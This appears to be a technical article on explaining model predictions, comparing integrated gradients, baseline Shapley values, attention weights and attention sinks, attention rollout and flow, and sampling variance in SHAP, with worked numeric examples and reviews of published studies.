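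For example, suppose a model has two logits, 2·x1 for the first class and 0 for the second, so its probabilities depend only on x1. Adding 10·x2 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the first logit's gradients with respect to x1 and x2 from 2 and 0 to 2 and 10. A saliency map for that logit would then rank x2 above x1. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't prevent this. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) likewise concludes that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs but very different logit gradients.

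Shapley values and integrated gradients have the same problem when they explain one logit out of several. Both methods are linear, so adding g to the logit adds the attributions for g. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the attributions also change from 2 and 0 to 2 and 10. Explaining a probability, or the difference between two logits, removes the effect of g. The single logit of a two-class model is already such a difference, so the earlier examples aren't affected.

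If logit gradients could be almost anything, it's puzzling that they often look like the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits contain an implicit model of how likely different images are within each class, and that the gradients reflect this model. They tested this by training image classifiers with an extra objective that made the implicit model fit the data better. The gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, and they got worse when Srinivas and Fleuret worsened the fit. The extra objective also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 78.0% to 72.2%. If Srinivas and Fleuret are right, a saliency map that resembles a dog may reflect what the network has learned about the appearance of dogs rather than what it uses to tell dogs from wolves.

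### When averaged gradients are usable

Standardising the features, by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, solves the problem of units. The gradient then gives the change in output per standard deviation of the feature.

Suppose a credit model's score rises by 0.0002 points per dollar of income and by 0.5 points per year in the current job. The slope for years in the job is 2,500 times the slope for income. If the standard deviations are $20,000 for income and 4 years for time in the job, the standardised slopes are 4 points for income and 2 for time in the job, so income ranks first.

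The average of such slopes reasonably summarizes how the model responds to small changes if every sample uses the same means and standard deviations, all the slopes are for the same output, and nobody rescales the samples individually. Unless the model is linear, the slopes vary from sample to sample, so the average should come with some indication of their spread. For example, the slopes of x² at −1 and 1 are −2 and 2, which average to 0.

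Standardising doesn't help with saturation. Slopes for yes/no features still have little meaning, since the data contain no small changes in those features. The average standardised slope is also still a rate, so it can't be read as a share of the average prediction.

### Integrated gradients

To get shares of a prediction gap from gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients. The method takes the slope at every point on the straight line from the baseline b to the sample x, averages these slopes, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

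φi = (xi − bi) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂xi at the point b + α·(x − b), dα

Here ∂f/∂xi is the slope for feature i, and α is the fraction of the distance covered. In the small model, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α), where the slopes are 2 + 4·α and 3 + 4·α. They rise linearly from 2 and 3 to 6 and 7, so their averages are 4 and 5. Each feature changes by 1, so the attributions are also 4 and 5, the same as the baseline Shapley values.

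The proof of efficiency is short. As α increases, each feature i moves at the speed xi − bi, so the output changes at the rate

Σ (xi − bi) · ∂f/∂xi

Adding up this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in output, f(x) − f(b). Adding up each feature's part separately gives the attributions. Integrated gradients also inherits linearity from the gradient. If samples share a baseline, the previous section's results for differences and signed averages apply too.

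In the saturation example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1.

Software usually can't compute the integral exactly, so it averages the slopes at points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough, and each calculation gives the slopes for all features. Using too few points can violate efficiency. With five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only the first two fall on the rising part of the example function, and the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the prediction gap reveals such errors.

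According to *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), real networks can need many points because the output may change quickly near the baseline and then level off. A short part of the line then provides most of the information, and the rest adds mainly noise.

### How integrated gradients relates to Shapley values

Integrated gradients corresponds to a method that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed for dividing costs when people can demand any amount of a service, not just all or nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the connection in terms of very small features. We can divide the change in each feature into m equal steps, compute Shapley values with every step as a separate player, and add up the values for each feature. As m increases, a typical random order mixes steps from different features more evenly, so its path stays closer to the straight line from the baseline to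 the sample. For a smooth model, the totals approach integrated gradients.

Their example of a function for which the two methods differ is (x1 + x2)³, with (5, 1) as the sample and (0, 0) as the baseline. The output rises from 0 to 216. Baseline Shapley adds x1 either first, which raises the output by 125, or second, which raises it by 215. The average is 170, leaving 46 for x2. Dividing each feature into more steps gives:

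| Steps per feature | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline Shapley) | 170 | 46 |
| 2 | 175 | 41 |
| 10 | 179 | 37 |
| No limit (integrated gradients) | 180 | 36 |

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) explains the difference. With a baseline of zero, Shapley values divide a product such as x1²·x2 equally between its features, while integrated gradients divides it in proportion to their exponents, so x1 gets two thirds. Multiplying out the cube gives four such terms.

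| Term | Value at (5, 1) | Baseline Shapley for x1, x2 | Integrated gradients for x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1³ | 125 | 125, 0 | 125, 0 |
| 3·x1²·x2 | 75 | 37.5, 37.5 | 50, 25 |
| 3·x1·x2² | 15 | 7.5, 7.5 | 5, 10 |
| x2³ | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Total | 216 | 170, 46 | 180, 36 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider an equal split naive for a function like x1¹⁰⁰·x2, where x1 is a factor 100 times and x2 once. But the exponent depends on how the feature is recorded. If the small model took the square root of x1 as its input, that input would appear squared in the formula. The predictions would be the same, and so would the baseline Shapley values of 4 and 5, because they depend only on the outputs at the four corners. Integrated gradients would give about 4.67 and 4.33, reversing the ranking. Affine scale invariance doesn't cover square roots or logarithms, so using the logarithm of income can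 change integrated gradients even if the predictions are identical.

The two methods agree for the small model because no feature in it has an exponent above 1. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the methods agree for any baseline if the model is a sum of smooth functions of single features and simple products of different features. In their simulations with ReLU networks, the methods also gave fairly similar results for other functions. They recommend baseline Shapley for tabular data because it also works for decision trees, which have no useful slopes.

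### A near tie between two features

Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley can differ sharply when a model takes the smaller of two values. For min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and a sample of (5, 1), integrated gradients gives x2 the entire output of 1, because x2 is the smaller feature all along the line from the baseline to the sample. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 0.5, because adding either feature first leaves the minimum at 0 and adding the other then raises it to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi print baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for this example, but these don't follow from their definition. The 2017 paper on integrated gradients gives the correct equal split for a similar sample, (1, 3).

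Integrated gradients attributions can jump between nearly identical samples, which matters when comparing samples. The method assigns all the credit to x2 at (1, 0.99) and all of it to x1 at (0.99, 1), while baseline Shapley gives both features 0.495 in both cases. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that such jumps are possible in networks that use ReLU or maximum functions. If the gradient changes at a limited rate, the attributions do too.

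### The axioms that single out each method

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both satisfy efficiency, linearity, symmetry, affine scale invariance and the null player property, so these properties are not enough to choose between them. Sundararajan and Najmi add one axiom for each method.

Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, raising that feature in the sample must not lower its attribution. Integrated gradients can violate this. In the minimum example, it gives x1 an attribution of 1 at (1, 3) but 0 at (5, 3), where x2 is the smaller value. The baseline Shapley value of x1 rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

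The axiom for integrated gradients is proportionality, which requires the attributions to be in proportion to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The attributions of 180 and 36 for the cube have the same 5:1 ratio as the sample's feature values, while 170 and 46 don't. Proportionality is easy to defend if the features are dollars that two people have put into the same investment, but harder to justify for features such as a person's age and blood pressure.

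These uniqueness claims, like the original ones from 2017, rely on theorems about sharing costs. Lundstrom and colleagues found that these theorems don't automatically apply to models, because a cost never falls when someone demands more and nobody's share is negative, whereas a model's output can fall when a feature rises. For example, the 2017 paper claimed that only path methods, which add up slopes along a route from the baseline to the sample, satisfy linearity, efficiency, the null player property and independence from how a network implements its function. The underlying theorem covers only routes on which no feature turns back. A route that overshoots the sample and returns also satisfies those conditions, but it can give a feature a negative attribution even if the model's output never falls as any feature moves towards its value in the sample.

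Adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, rules this out. Any method that satisfies it along with linearity, efficiency and the null player property must be an average over routes without reversals. Baseline Shapley averages over n! routes that change one feature at a time, and integrated gradients uses only the straight line.

The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found other paths that preserve it too. Symmetry applies only when two features have equal values in both the sample and the baseline, so a path can be straight in those cases and bend in others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that if affine scale invariance is also required, the straight line is the only single path without reversals that qualifies. They also proved that integrated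 gradients is the only method, path-based or not, that satisfies linearity, efficiency, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. They doubt that any one method is best for every purpose.

*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) connects baseline Shapley and integrated gradients by adding features in randomly ordered groups and using integrated gradients within each group. Groups of one feature give baseline Shapley, and a single group containing every feature gives integrated gradients. All the methods in between satisfy eight axioms that the two extremes share, including efficiency and affine scale invariance. The pixels of an MNIST image can be ordered in about 3 × 10¹⁹³⁰ ways, so exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute. Schut and colleagues found that even large groups gave maps very similar to sampled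 baseline Shapley values, with a small fraction of the computation.

### Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients

As with baseline Shapley values, a feature gets zero attribution if it has the same value in the sample and the baseline. With a black baseline, this includes every black pixel, and Lundstrom and colleagues note that this is a problem if the picture shows a blackbird. A mean baseline likewise gives zero to features at their average value. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a model of the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic behaviour. With the system's mean state as the baseline, all three variables appeared to have little importance near the centre of the system's range.

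Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that readers can treat the attributions as shares of the prediction. Cui and Fan found that this isn't always possible, because DETR, an object-detection network, returned boxes and class scores even for an entirely black image. They still argue for a baseline of zeros, because zero is the natural reference for a pixel, and they measure the output relative to what the network returns for that baseline. But the MNIST experiment shows that zero can also mean white, so their argument works only if zero means black in the network's input format.

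Some researchers report results for more than one baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, used both a flat signal of zeros and random noise with the same mean and variance as the training data. The flat signal represents no recording, while the noise keeps these overall statistics but removes the patterns over time.

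The choice of baseline can have a large effect on measured performance. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 photographs, using a score that is higher when maps identify pixels that strongly affect the prediction. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with zeros, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's method replaces the straight line with a path from coarse to fine detail, and its scores ranged only from 0.314 to 0.345. But a blurred copy is different for each photograph, so those attributions don't share a zero point.

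Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over a background set instead of relying on a single baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the attributions then sum to the prediction minus the average prediction for the background, as marginal Shapley values do. For the small model with background rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), both methods give 2 and 2.5 at (1, 1). A black pixel can now get credit because some of the background images have other colours there. Each feature's signed attributions again average to zero over the background set.

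Other recent methods choose baselines separately for each sample, which makes attributions harder to compare between samples. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, use mixtures of the sample and a default input as baselines to get closer to Shapley values. In the small model, half the baselines would be (0, 0), a quarter (1, 0) and a quarter (0, 1). The average attributions are 3.5 and 4.25, which sum to 7.75 instead of 9. Liu and colleagues aim only for the right relative sizes, and here the ratio is close to that of the Shapley values. But the average baseline prediction depends on the sample, so subtracting one sample's attributions from another's no longer gives the difference between their predictions.

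Martino and Tschiatschek define the baseline by the network's prediction instead of by the input. Their method changes the sample step by step towards a point where the network considers every class equally likely, and adds up the slopes of the chosen class's logit along the way. This gives "no information" a clear meaning, so nobody has to decide whether black or grey represents absence. The attributions sum to the difference in the logit between the sample and the point the method actually reaches. Equal probabilities require only that the logits equal one another, so two samples can reach equally uncertain points with different logits. Comparing their attributions would then require the correction for unequal baselines from the previous section.

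Changing the path can also break linearity. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists many variants, including Guided Integrated Gradients, which reduces noise by moving first along the features with the smallest slopes. The exact attributions still sum to the difference in the model's output between the baseline and the sample, because the output changes by the same total along any continuous path between them. But the path depends on the model, and an ensemble's path can differ from its members' paths, so averaging the members' attributions may not give the ensemble's.

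## Attention weights: shares that sum to one, but not to the prediction

Unlike integrated gradients, attention weights don't require a baseline or a path from it to the sample, because a transformer computes them during every prediction and software only has to record them. However, they describe how a layer mixes information, and they sum to 1 whatever the model predicts.

### One attention step

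An attention head updates the vector of a token i in four steps.

1. It computes a score s_ij for every token j available to i. The score is the dot product of i's query vector and j's key vector (multiply the matching entries and add up the results), divided by √d, where d is the number of entries.

2. The softmax function turns the scores into weights: w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ over k of exp(s_ik).

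3. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors: o_i = Σ over j of w_ij·v_j.

4. The layer passes o_i through a further linear map and adds the result to the existing vector of token i, together with the results from the other heads.

Suppose a model rates film reviews, and one head in its last layer attends to only two words, "the" with a score of 1.39 and "superb" with a score of 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 4 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2. With a weight of 1, the value vector of "the" would add 0.1 to the logit for a positive review, and that of "superb" would add 4.

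| | "the" | "superb" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Effect on the logit at full weight | 0.1 | 4 | |
| Contribution to the logit | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

"The" gets four times as much attention as "superb" and contributes a tenth as much.

The head computes its weights from queries and keys alone, so they can't reflect how the value vectors affect the prediction. If the value of "superb" were −4 instead of 4, the head would lower the logit by 0.72, but the weights, which are never negative, would still be 0.8 and 0.2.

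Attention weights also have no reference input. Adding the same number to every attention score leaves the weights unchanged, so a weight compares a token with the other tokens in the same text, not with a neutral or absent version of itself.

Changing the units of an input does not change the attention weights if the network's first layer undoes the conversion, because the queries and keys stay the same.

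Averages are harder to interpret because an even share shrinks as the text grows. The even share also varies within a single text in a left-to-right model, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If four tokens all spread their attention evenly, the first receives a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, and the last receives 0.25. A heat map of total attention would make the first token look about eight times as important as the last, even though no token gave it more weight than the others available.

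### Attention sinks

Real models favour the opening token much more strongly than this. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, it receives the most attention in 98% of heads, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies. This token is often just a marker for the start of the text. Tokens that receive a large share of attention but carry little content are called attention sinks. Other examples are separator symbols in older language models and patches of plain background in image models.

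*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how Xiao and colleagues came to name attention sinks. They were trying to save memory by keeping only a model's most recent tokens. As soon as the opening tokens dropped out, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, jumped by orders of magnitude. Keeping just four opening tokens returned perplexity to its earlier level.

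The usual explanation for attention sinks is that the weights have to sum to 1. A head that attends to earlier mentions of a name may have none to attend to, but softmax still distributes all of its attention across the available tokens. If most of that attention goes to a token with a very small value vector, the head adds almost nothing. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment in which sinks disappeared once each head had a gate for turning its output down. The paper describes the first token as a "dumping ground" for models without such a gate.

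Some recent models have a learned sink parameter that takes some of each head's attention, so the weights of the real tokens sum to less than 1. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has such a parameter.

### Image tokens that attract attention and add little

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) measured both the attention that sinks receive and what they add to the output in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They tested ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on photographs where the answer depends on a small object. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside that object and received at least 100 times an even share of the attention within the image. Seven models had strong sinks. The figures below are for the layer where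 each model's sinks were strongest.

| Model | Sinks' share of in-image attention | Size of their contribution relative to the output |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 |

In the four models above Gemma-4, every layer can attend to the whole prompt. Their image sinks took 0.29 to 0.77 of the attention within the image but supplied only 0.03 to 0.16 of the output's size. These ranges have different denominators, because the attention figure covers only the image while the output also includes the text's contribution. The text has its own sink, which took 40% to 57% of the question's attention on average in these models, so the image sinks' share of all attention was well below 0.77. The value vectors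 provide more direct evidence, since those of the image sinks were less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's.

Zhang and colleagues also found that an image token becomes a sink when its key vector points in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. When they gave the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the in-image attention. When they removed the similarity from the real image sinks, the attention went back to the text sink and accuracy changed by at most three points. The most-attended image token was then on the relevant object in 16% to 72% of images, up from none.

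This affects software that uses attention to decide where to zoom in. With Qwen3-VL-8B, crops based on the original attention map missed the object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for the corrected map.

Gemma-4 is the exception. Most of its layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens, and the question is too far from the text sink to reach it. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, but their value vectors are of ordinary size and dominate the output. (A relative size above 1 means that other contributions partly cancel theirs.) Attention maps for Gemma-4 and Pixtral would look much the same, although the sinks supply most of the output in Gemma-4 and very little in Pixtral.

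### Whether sinks are inert

A sink with a small value vector can still matter, because it also determines how much attention is left for other tokens. In the film review example, setting the value of "the" to zero lowers the head's contribution from 0.88 to 0.8. Removing "the" gives "superb" a weight of 1 and raises the head's contribution to 4.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difference in image models. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal size. Setting these vectors to zero hardly changed the model's final representation of the image, but blocking attention to the sink disrupted it. Other sinks, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal size and sent the same information to many tokens. Removing that contribution changed the result. Both kinds appear as a bright vertical stripe in an attention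 map, so telling them apart requires the value vectors.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, argue that even a small value vector can affect the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.2 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions). The sink's value vector points slightly against them, at about −0.2. They suggest that many small attention weights would otherwise add up to a meaningless contribution in the ordinary tokens' shared direction, and that the sink cancels it.

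To test this, they gradually shrank the sink's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30, without changing the attention weights. Perplexity rose steadily, so the vector was affecting the model's predictions. With the vector at zero, the heads that had produced small outputs in various directions all produced outputs in the ordinary tokens' shared direction.

Their other argument concerns the size of a head's output. If the sink receives a share α of the attention, they approximate the output's size as

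√(α²·s² + 2·α·(1 − α)·γ + (1 − α)²·κ²)

where s is the size of the sink's value vector, κ the typical size of the others and γ the average dot product between them and the sink's. They found that the output was smallest at some α below 1, and took this as a sign of active opposition. But the formula also gives a minimum below 1 for vectors at right angles. With s = 0.2 and κ = 1, the minimum is at α = 0.96 if the cosine is 0 and at 0.93 if it is −0.2. The shrinking experiment is therefore the better evidence, although it can't rule out that later layers simply rely on the sink's vector as a constant.

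Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues found similar geometry in five models from three families (*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, 2026). The sink's value vector was typically 5% to 30% of the usual size, with a cosine of −0.1 to −0.2 to the others. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that text sinks contribute to the output. In the four full-attention models with strong image sinks, the text sink's contribution was 0.38 to 0.66 times the size of the output, since even a small vector can contribute substantially when it receives most of the attention.

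How much a model depends on its sinks also varies with its design. Removing them can severely harm models that generate text from left to right, but *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that it does only minor harm to diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several rounds.

### Why attention weights aren't Shapley values of the prediction

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky set out to prove that attention weights can't be Shapley values of any game, except in the trivial case where every token gets equal attention. They first suppose the opposite, so that each token's Shapley value is the attention it receives from all the tokens, including itself. By efficiency, the payoff for all the tokens together is then the total attention. The proof has two cases.

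A token that attends to others distributes weights that sum to 1, so adding it to any group raises the group's total attention by exactly 1. Its Shapley value must therefore be 1. But some tokens receive more attention than others, so the attention a token receives can't always equal its Shapley value.

If a token attends to nothing, as is true of the input embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), adding it to a group changes nothing, because the other tokens would have divided the same total attention among themselves without it. Its Shapley value must therefore be 0, but at least one such token receives attention.

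This argument assumes that attention is redistributed when a token leaves, and that the payoff for every group is its total attention. Efficiency determines only the payoff for the full set. Without these assumptions, any list of numbers can be Shapley values for some choice of payoffs. If the payoff for a group is the sum of its members' numbers, each token adds its own number whatever the order, so that number is its Shapley value.

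The film review example gives different Shapley values for three games. All three assume a payoff of 0 when both words are absent.

| Payoff | Only "the" | Only "superb" | Both | Shapley values of "the", "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the attention weights | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Contribution to the logit; an absent word's value is 0 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.08, 0.8 |
| Contribution to the logit; an absent word's attention goes to the other word | 0.1 | 4 | 0.88 | −1.51, 2.39 |

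In the top row, the attention weights are Shapley values, but of a game whose payoff is unrelated to the review's rating. Shapley values are therefore useful for explaining the rating only if the payoff is the model's output. In the bottom row, "the" gets a negative value because its presence takes attention away from "superb". Neither its attention weight nor its contribution of 0.08 shows this effect.

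### Rollout and flow

Attention weights describe one layer at a time, so in 2020 Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each route through the layers and adds up the products. Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of connections between layers and finds the largest flow through the whole network from input to output. Under attention flow, a token's attribution is the flow out of it.

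Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reject rollout for the same reason they reject attention weights, but claim that attention flows are Shapley values if all the players come from one layer and the payoff is the total flow. They reason that tokens in the same layer are not connected to each other, so blocking one doesn't affect the flow through the others.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that such tokens can still be limited by shared capacity in later layers. Suppose A and B each have a connection of capacity 0.5 to a token C, and C has a single onward connection, also of capacity 0.5. Either A or B alone can send 0.5 through C, but together they can still send only 0.5, so whichever is added second contributes nothing.

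| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout along these routes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One maximum flow | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Another maximum flow | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Separate maximum flow for each token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values, with the flow recalculated for each group | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A maximum-flow algorithm could return 0.5 for A and 0 for B, although the two are interchangeable. This would break symmetry, so these values can't be the Shapley values of the flow through the network. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky avoid the problem only by calculating the flow once, with all the tokens present, and subtracting a token's outflow when that token is removed. The payoff is then a sum of fixed numbers, so their claim that the outflows are Shapley values is trivially true, as it would be for any list of numbers.

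Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, object that the fixed numbers aren't well defined, because many flows can reach the same maximum. They add a penalty that makes the solution unique, which would divide the 0.5 equally between A and B. Metzger and colleagues instead calculate a separate flow for each token and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. They acknowledge that this makes the flows Shapley values "trivially". In the example, this sum is twice what the network can carry.

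None of these payoffs is the model's output. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still repeats the claim that attention flows are Shapley values.

Tracing attention through the layers doesn't reliably produce better explanations than the raw weights. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of tokens in five text classification data sets and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability. Attention rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five, while attention flow did better on four. Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP beat raw attention on all five, though sometimes by very little. On Yelp reviews, Kernel SHAP scored 0.385 and raw attention 0.383.

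### The dispute over attention as explanation

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) recounts a 2019 debate over whether raw attention weights can explain predictions. Jain and Wallace found that the weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could often produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith changed the weights directly and found that large ones often didn't mark the most important parts of the text. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that these findings didn't make attention useless as an explanation, and proposed four tests of when it could serve as one. In one of those tests, however, they also managed to train models with alternative weights.

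Most of these experiments used text classifiers built on recurrent networks, with a single attention step near the end. Replacing the attention weights with random ones hardly affects such classifiers, but making the weights equal badly damages a translation model. The early results may therefore be weak evidence about models that depend on attention.

Bastings and Filippova thought the debate had overlooked why a developer who wants to know which words mattered to a prediction would use attention, when other methods are designed for that purpose. Gradients and similar methods follow the whole computation from input to output. Attention weights describe one point along the way, where each token's vector may already contain information from other words. Attention is easy to extract, but a gradient takes only one more line of code and a backward pass. Bastings and Filippova still consider attention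 worth studying for what it reveals about how a model works.

Their argument holds for what the methods are designed to measure, but gradient methods don't always give better explanations. *ICE* (2026) tests whether attributions predict the effect of text changes better than random scores do. For a Qwen model on IMDB film reviews, attention beat random scores 94.9% of the time and gradients 91.4%. For GPT-2 on another data set, the figures were 15.8% and 14.8%, so both methods were much worse than random. These are among the most extreme results, but they show that the model and data can matter more than the choice between attention and gradients.

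In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether giving important tokens more attention improves predictions. They first found that function tokens, such as prepositions and commas, can help a model use earlier text. For example, adding commas at likely clause boundaries damaged predictions less than adding random words did. They then raised the scores of all function tokens before the softmax step, which increased the attention these tokens received by 16% to 24%.

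GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved over short distances but got slightly worse over long ones, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B appeared to get worse, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not how much attention they receive. They tested only models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and confirmed the increase in attention only between tokens five positions apart. They also raised the scores in every layer and head at once, so harmful changes in some heads could have masked a benefit in a few others.

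### Repairs that include the value vectors

The simplest fix is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector. This value-weighted attention gives a low score to an attention sink with a tiny value vector. The scores have no sign, and they don't generally sum to the length of the output vector, because value vectors that point in different directions partly cancel.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weights also take direction into account. If v_j is the value vector of token j after the layer's linear map, its contribution weight is

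c_ij = (o_i · w_ij·v_j) / ‖o_i‖²

where the first dot in the bracket is a dot product, o_i is the output after the same map and ‖o_i‖ is its length. This equals the attention weight multiplied by the relative length of the value vector and by the cosine of the angle between it and the output. Since the vectors w_ij·v_j add up to o_i, the numerators add up to o_i · o_i, and the contribution weights sum to 1. A token that pushes against the output gets a negative score. Another version compares each contribution with the combined output of all the heads, so that the scores sum to 1 across the whole layer.

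In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained only 5.5% of the variation in contribution weights, or 45% excluding the opening token. Combining attention with direction raised the 45% to 83%.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also removed tokens in four language models by setting the tokens' value vectors to zero. Contribution weights, with the sign ignored, were better than attention or value-weighted attention at identifying the tokens whose removal did the most harm. The main results exclude sinks, because removing them does so much damage that it would obscure the differences between ordinary tokens. The test somewhat favours contribution weights, because it sets value vectors to zero without redistributing attention, which is the change those weights describe.

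Contribution weights are shares of the layer's output, so they don't show which way that output moves the prediction. If we count only the effect on the logit, the contribution weights in the film review example are 0.08/0.88 = 0.09 for "the" and 0.91 for "superb". If both value vectors were reversed, the head would lower the logit by 0.88, but the contribution weights would be the same. Contribution weights can also become very large when contributions nearly cancel. With a value of −0.5 for "the", the contributions would be −0.4 and 0.8, and the contribution weights would be −1 and 2.

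Using contributions to the logit instead of attention weights avoids both problems. In the last layer, each head's contributions sum to what the head adds directly to the logit, as long as any rescaling between the layer and the logit is held fixed. The rest of the logit comes from other heads and other parts of the network.

All these repairs pass the test of units for the same reason as attention weights do. They differ on the other three questions.

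| Score | What the scores sum to | What zero means | What an average over samples means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-weighted attention | No fixed quantity | The token adds nothing to the mix | Typical size of the contribution, without direction |
| Contribution weight | 1, for the whole output of the head or layer | The token adds nothing in the direction of the output | Average share of outputs that differ in size and direction |
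| Contribution to the logit | The head's direct addition to the logit | The token adds nothing directly to the logit | Share of the head's average direct addition |
| Flow with a unique solution | The total flow | No flow passes through the token | Average flow, which depends on text length |

Only differences in contributions to the logit reflect a difference in output between samples, and they cover only one head's part of it. These contributions also belong to positions in a layer, not to the original words. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "the" may contain information that earlier layers copied from "superb", so a large contribution from that position need not come from the word "the". Shapley values with the words as players and the logit as the payoff avoid this problem, but they require a baseline.

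## How computed SHAP values vary from run to run

Each feature has exactly one Shapley value for a given model, input, background and rule for absent features. But software often estimates that value from a random sample of feature sets, and it usually draws the background rows at random too. Two runs can therefore give different attributions for the same prediction, even when both sets have the correct sum.

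### Sampled orders and sampled sets

The most direct way to estimate Shapley values is to add the features in random orders and average the change in output from each feature. For the model f(x1, x2) = 10 + 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 4·x1·x2, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the changes for x1 and x2 are 2 and 7 if x1 is added first, and 6 and 3 if x2 is added first. If x1 comes first in two of three random orders, the estimates are 3.33 and 5.67 instead of the exact values, 4 and 5. The estimates still sum to 9 because the two changes sum to 9 in every order.

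Using each order together with its reverse removes this error for any model whose interactions involve only two features at a time, because each feature in a pair then comes second exactly once.

Musco and Witter (2024) explain in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that the first sampling methods drew a separate sample of feature sets for each feature. Efficiency then holds only approximately. If the samples for both features in the small model contained only the empty set, the estimates would be 2 and 3, which sum to 5.

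Kernel SHAP uses every sampled set for all the features at once. It relies on the weighted regression that Shapley values solve, which minimises

Σ over sets S of w(|S|) · [Σ over i in S of φi − (v(S) − v(∅))]²

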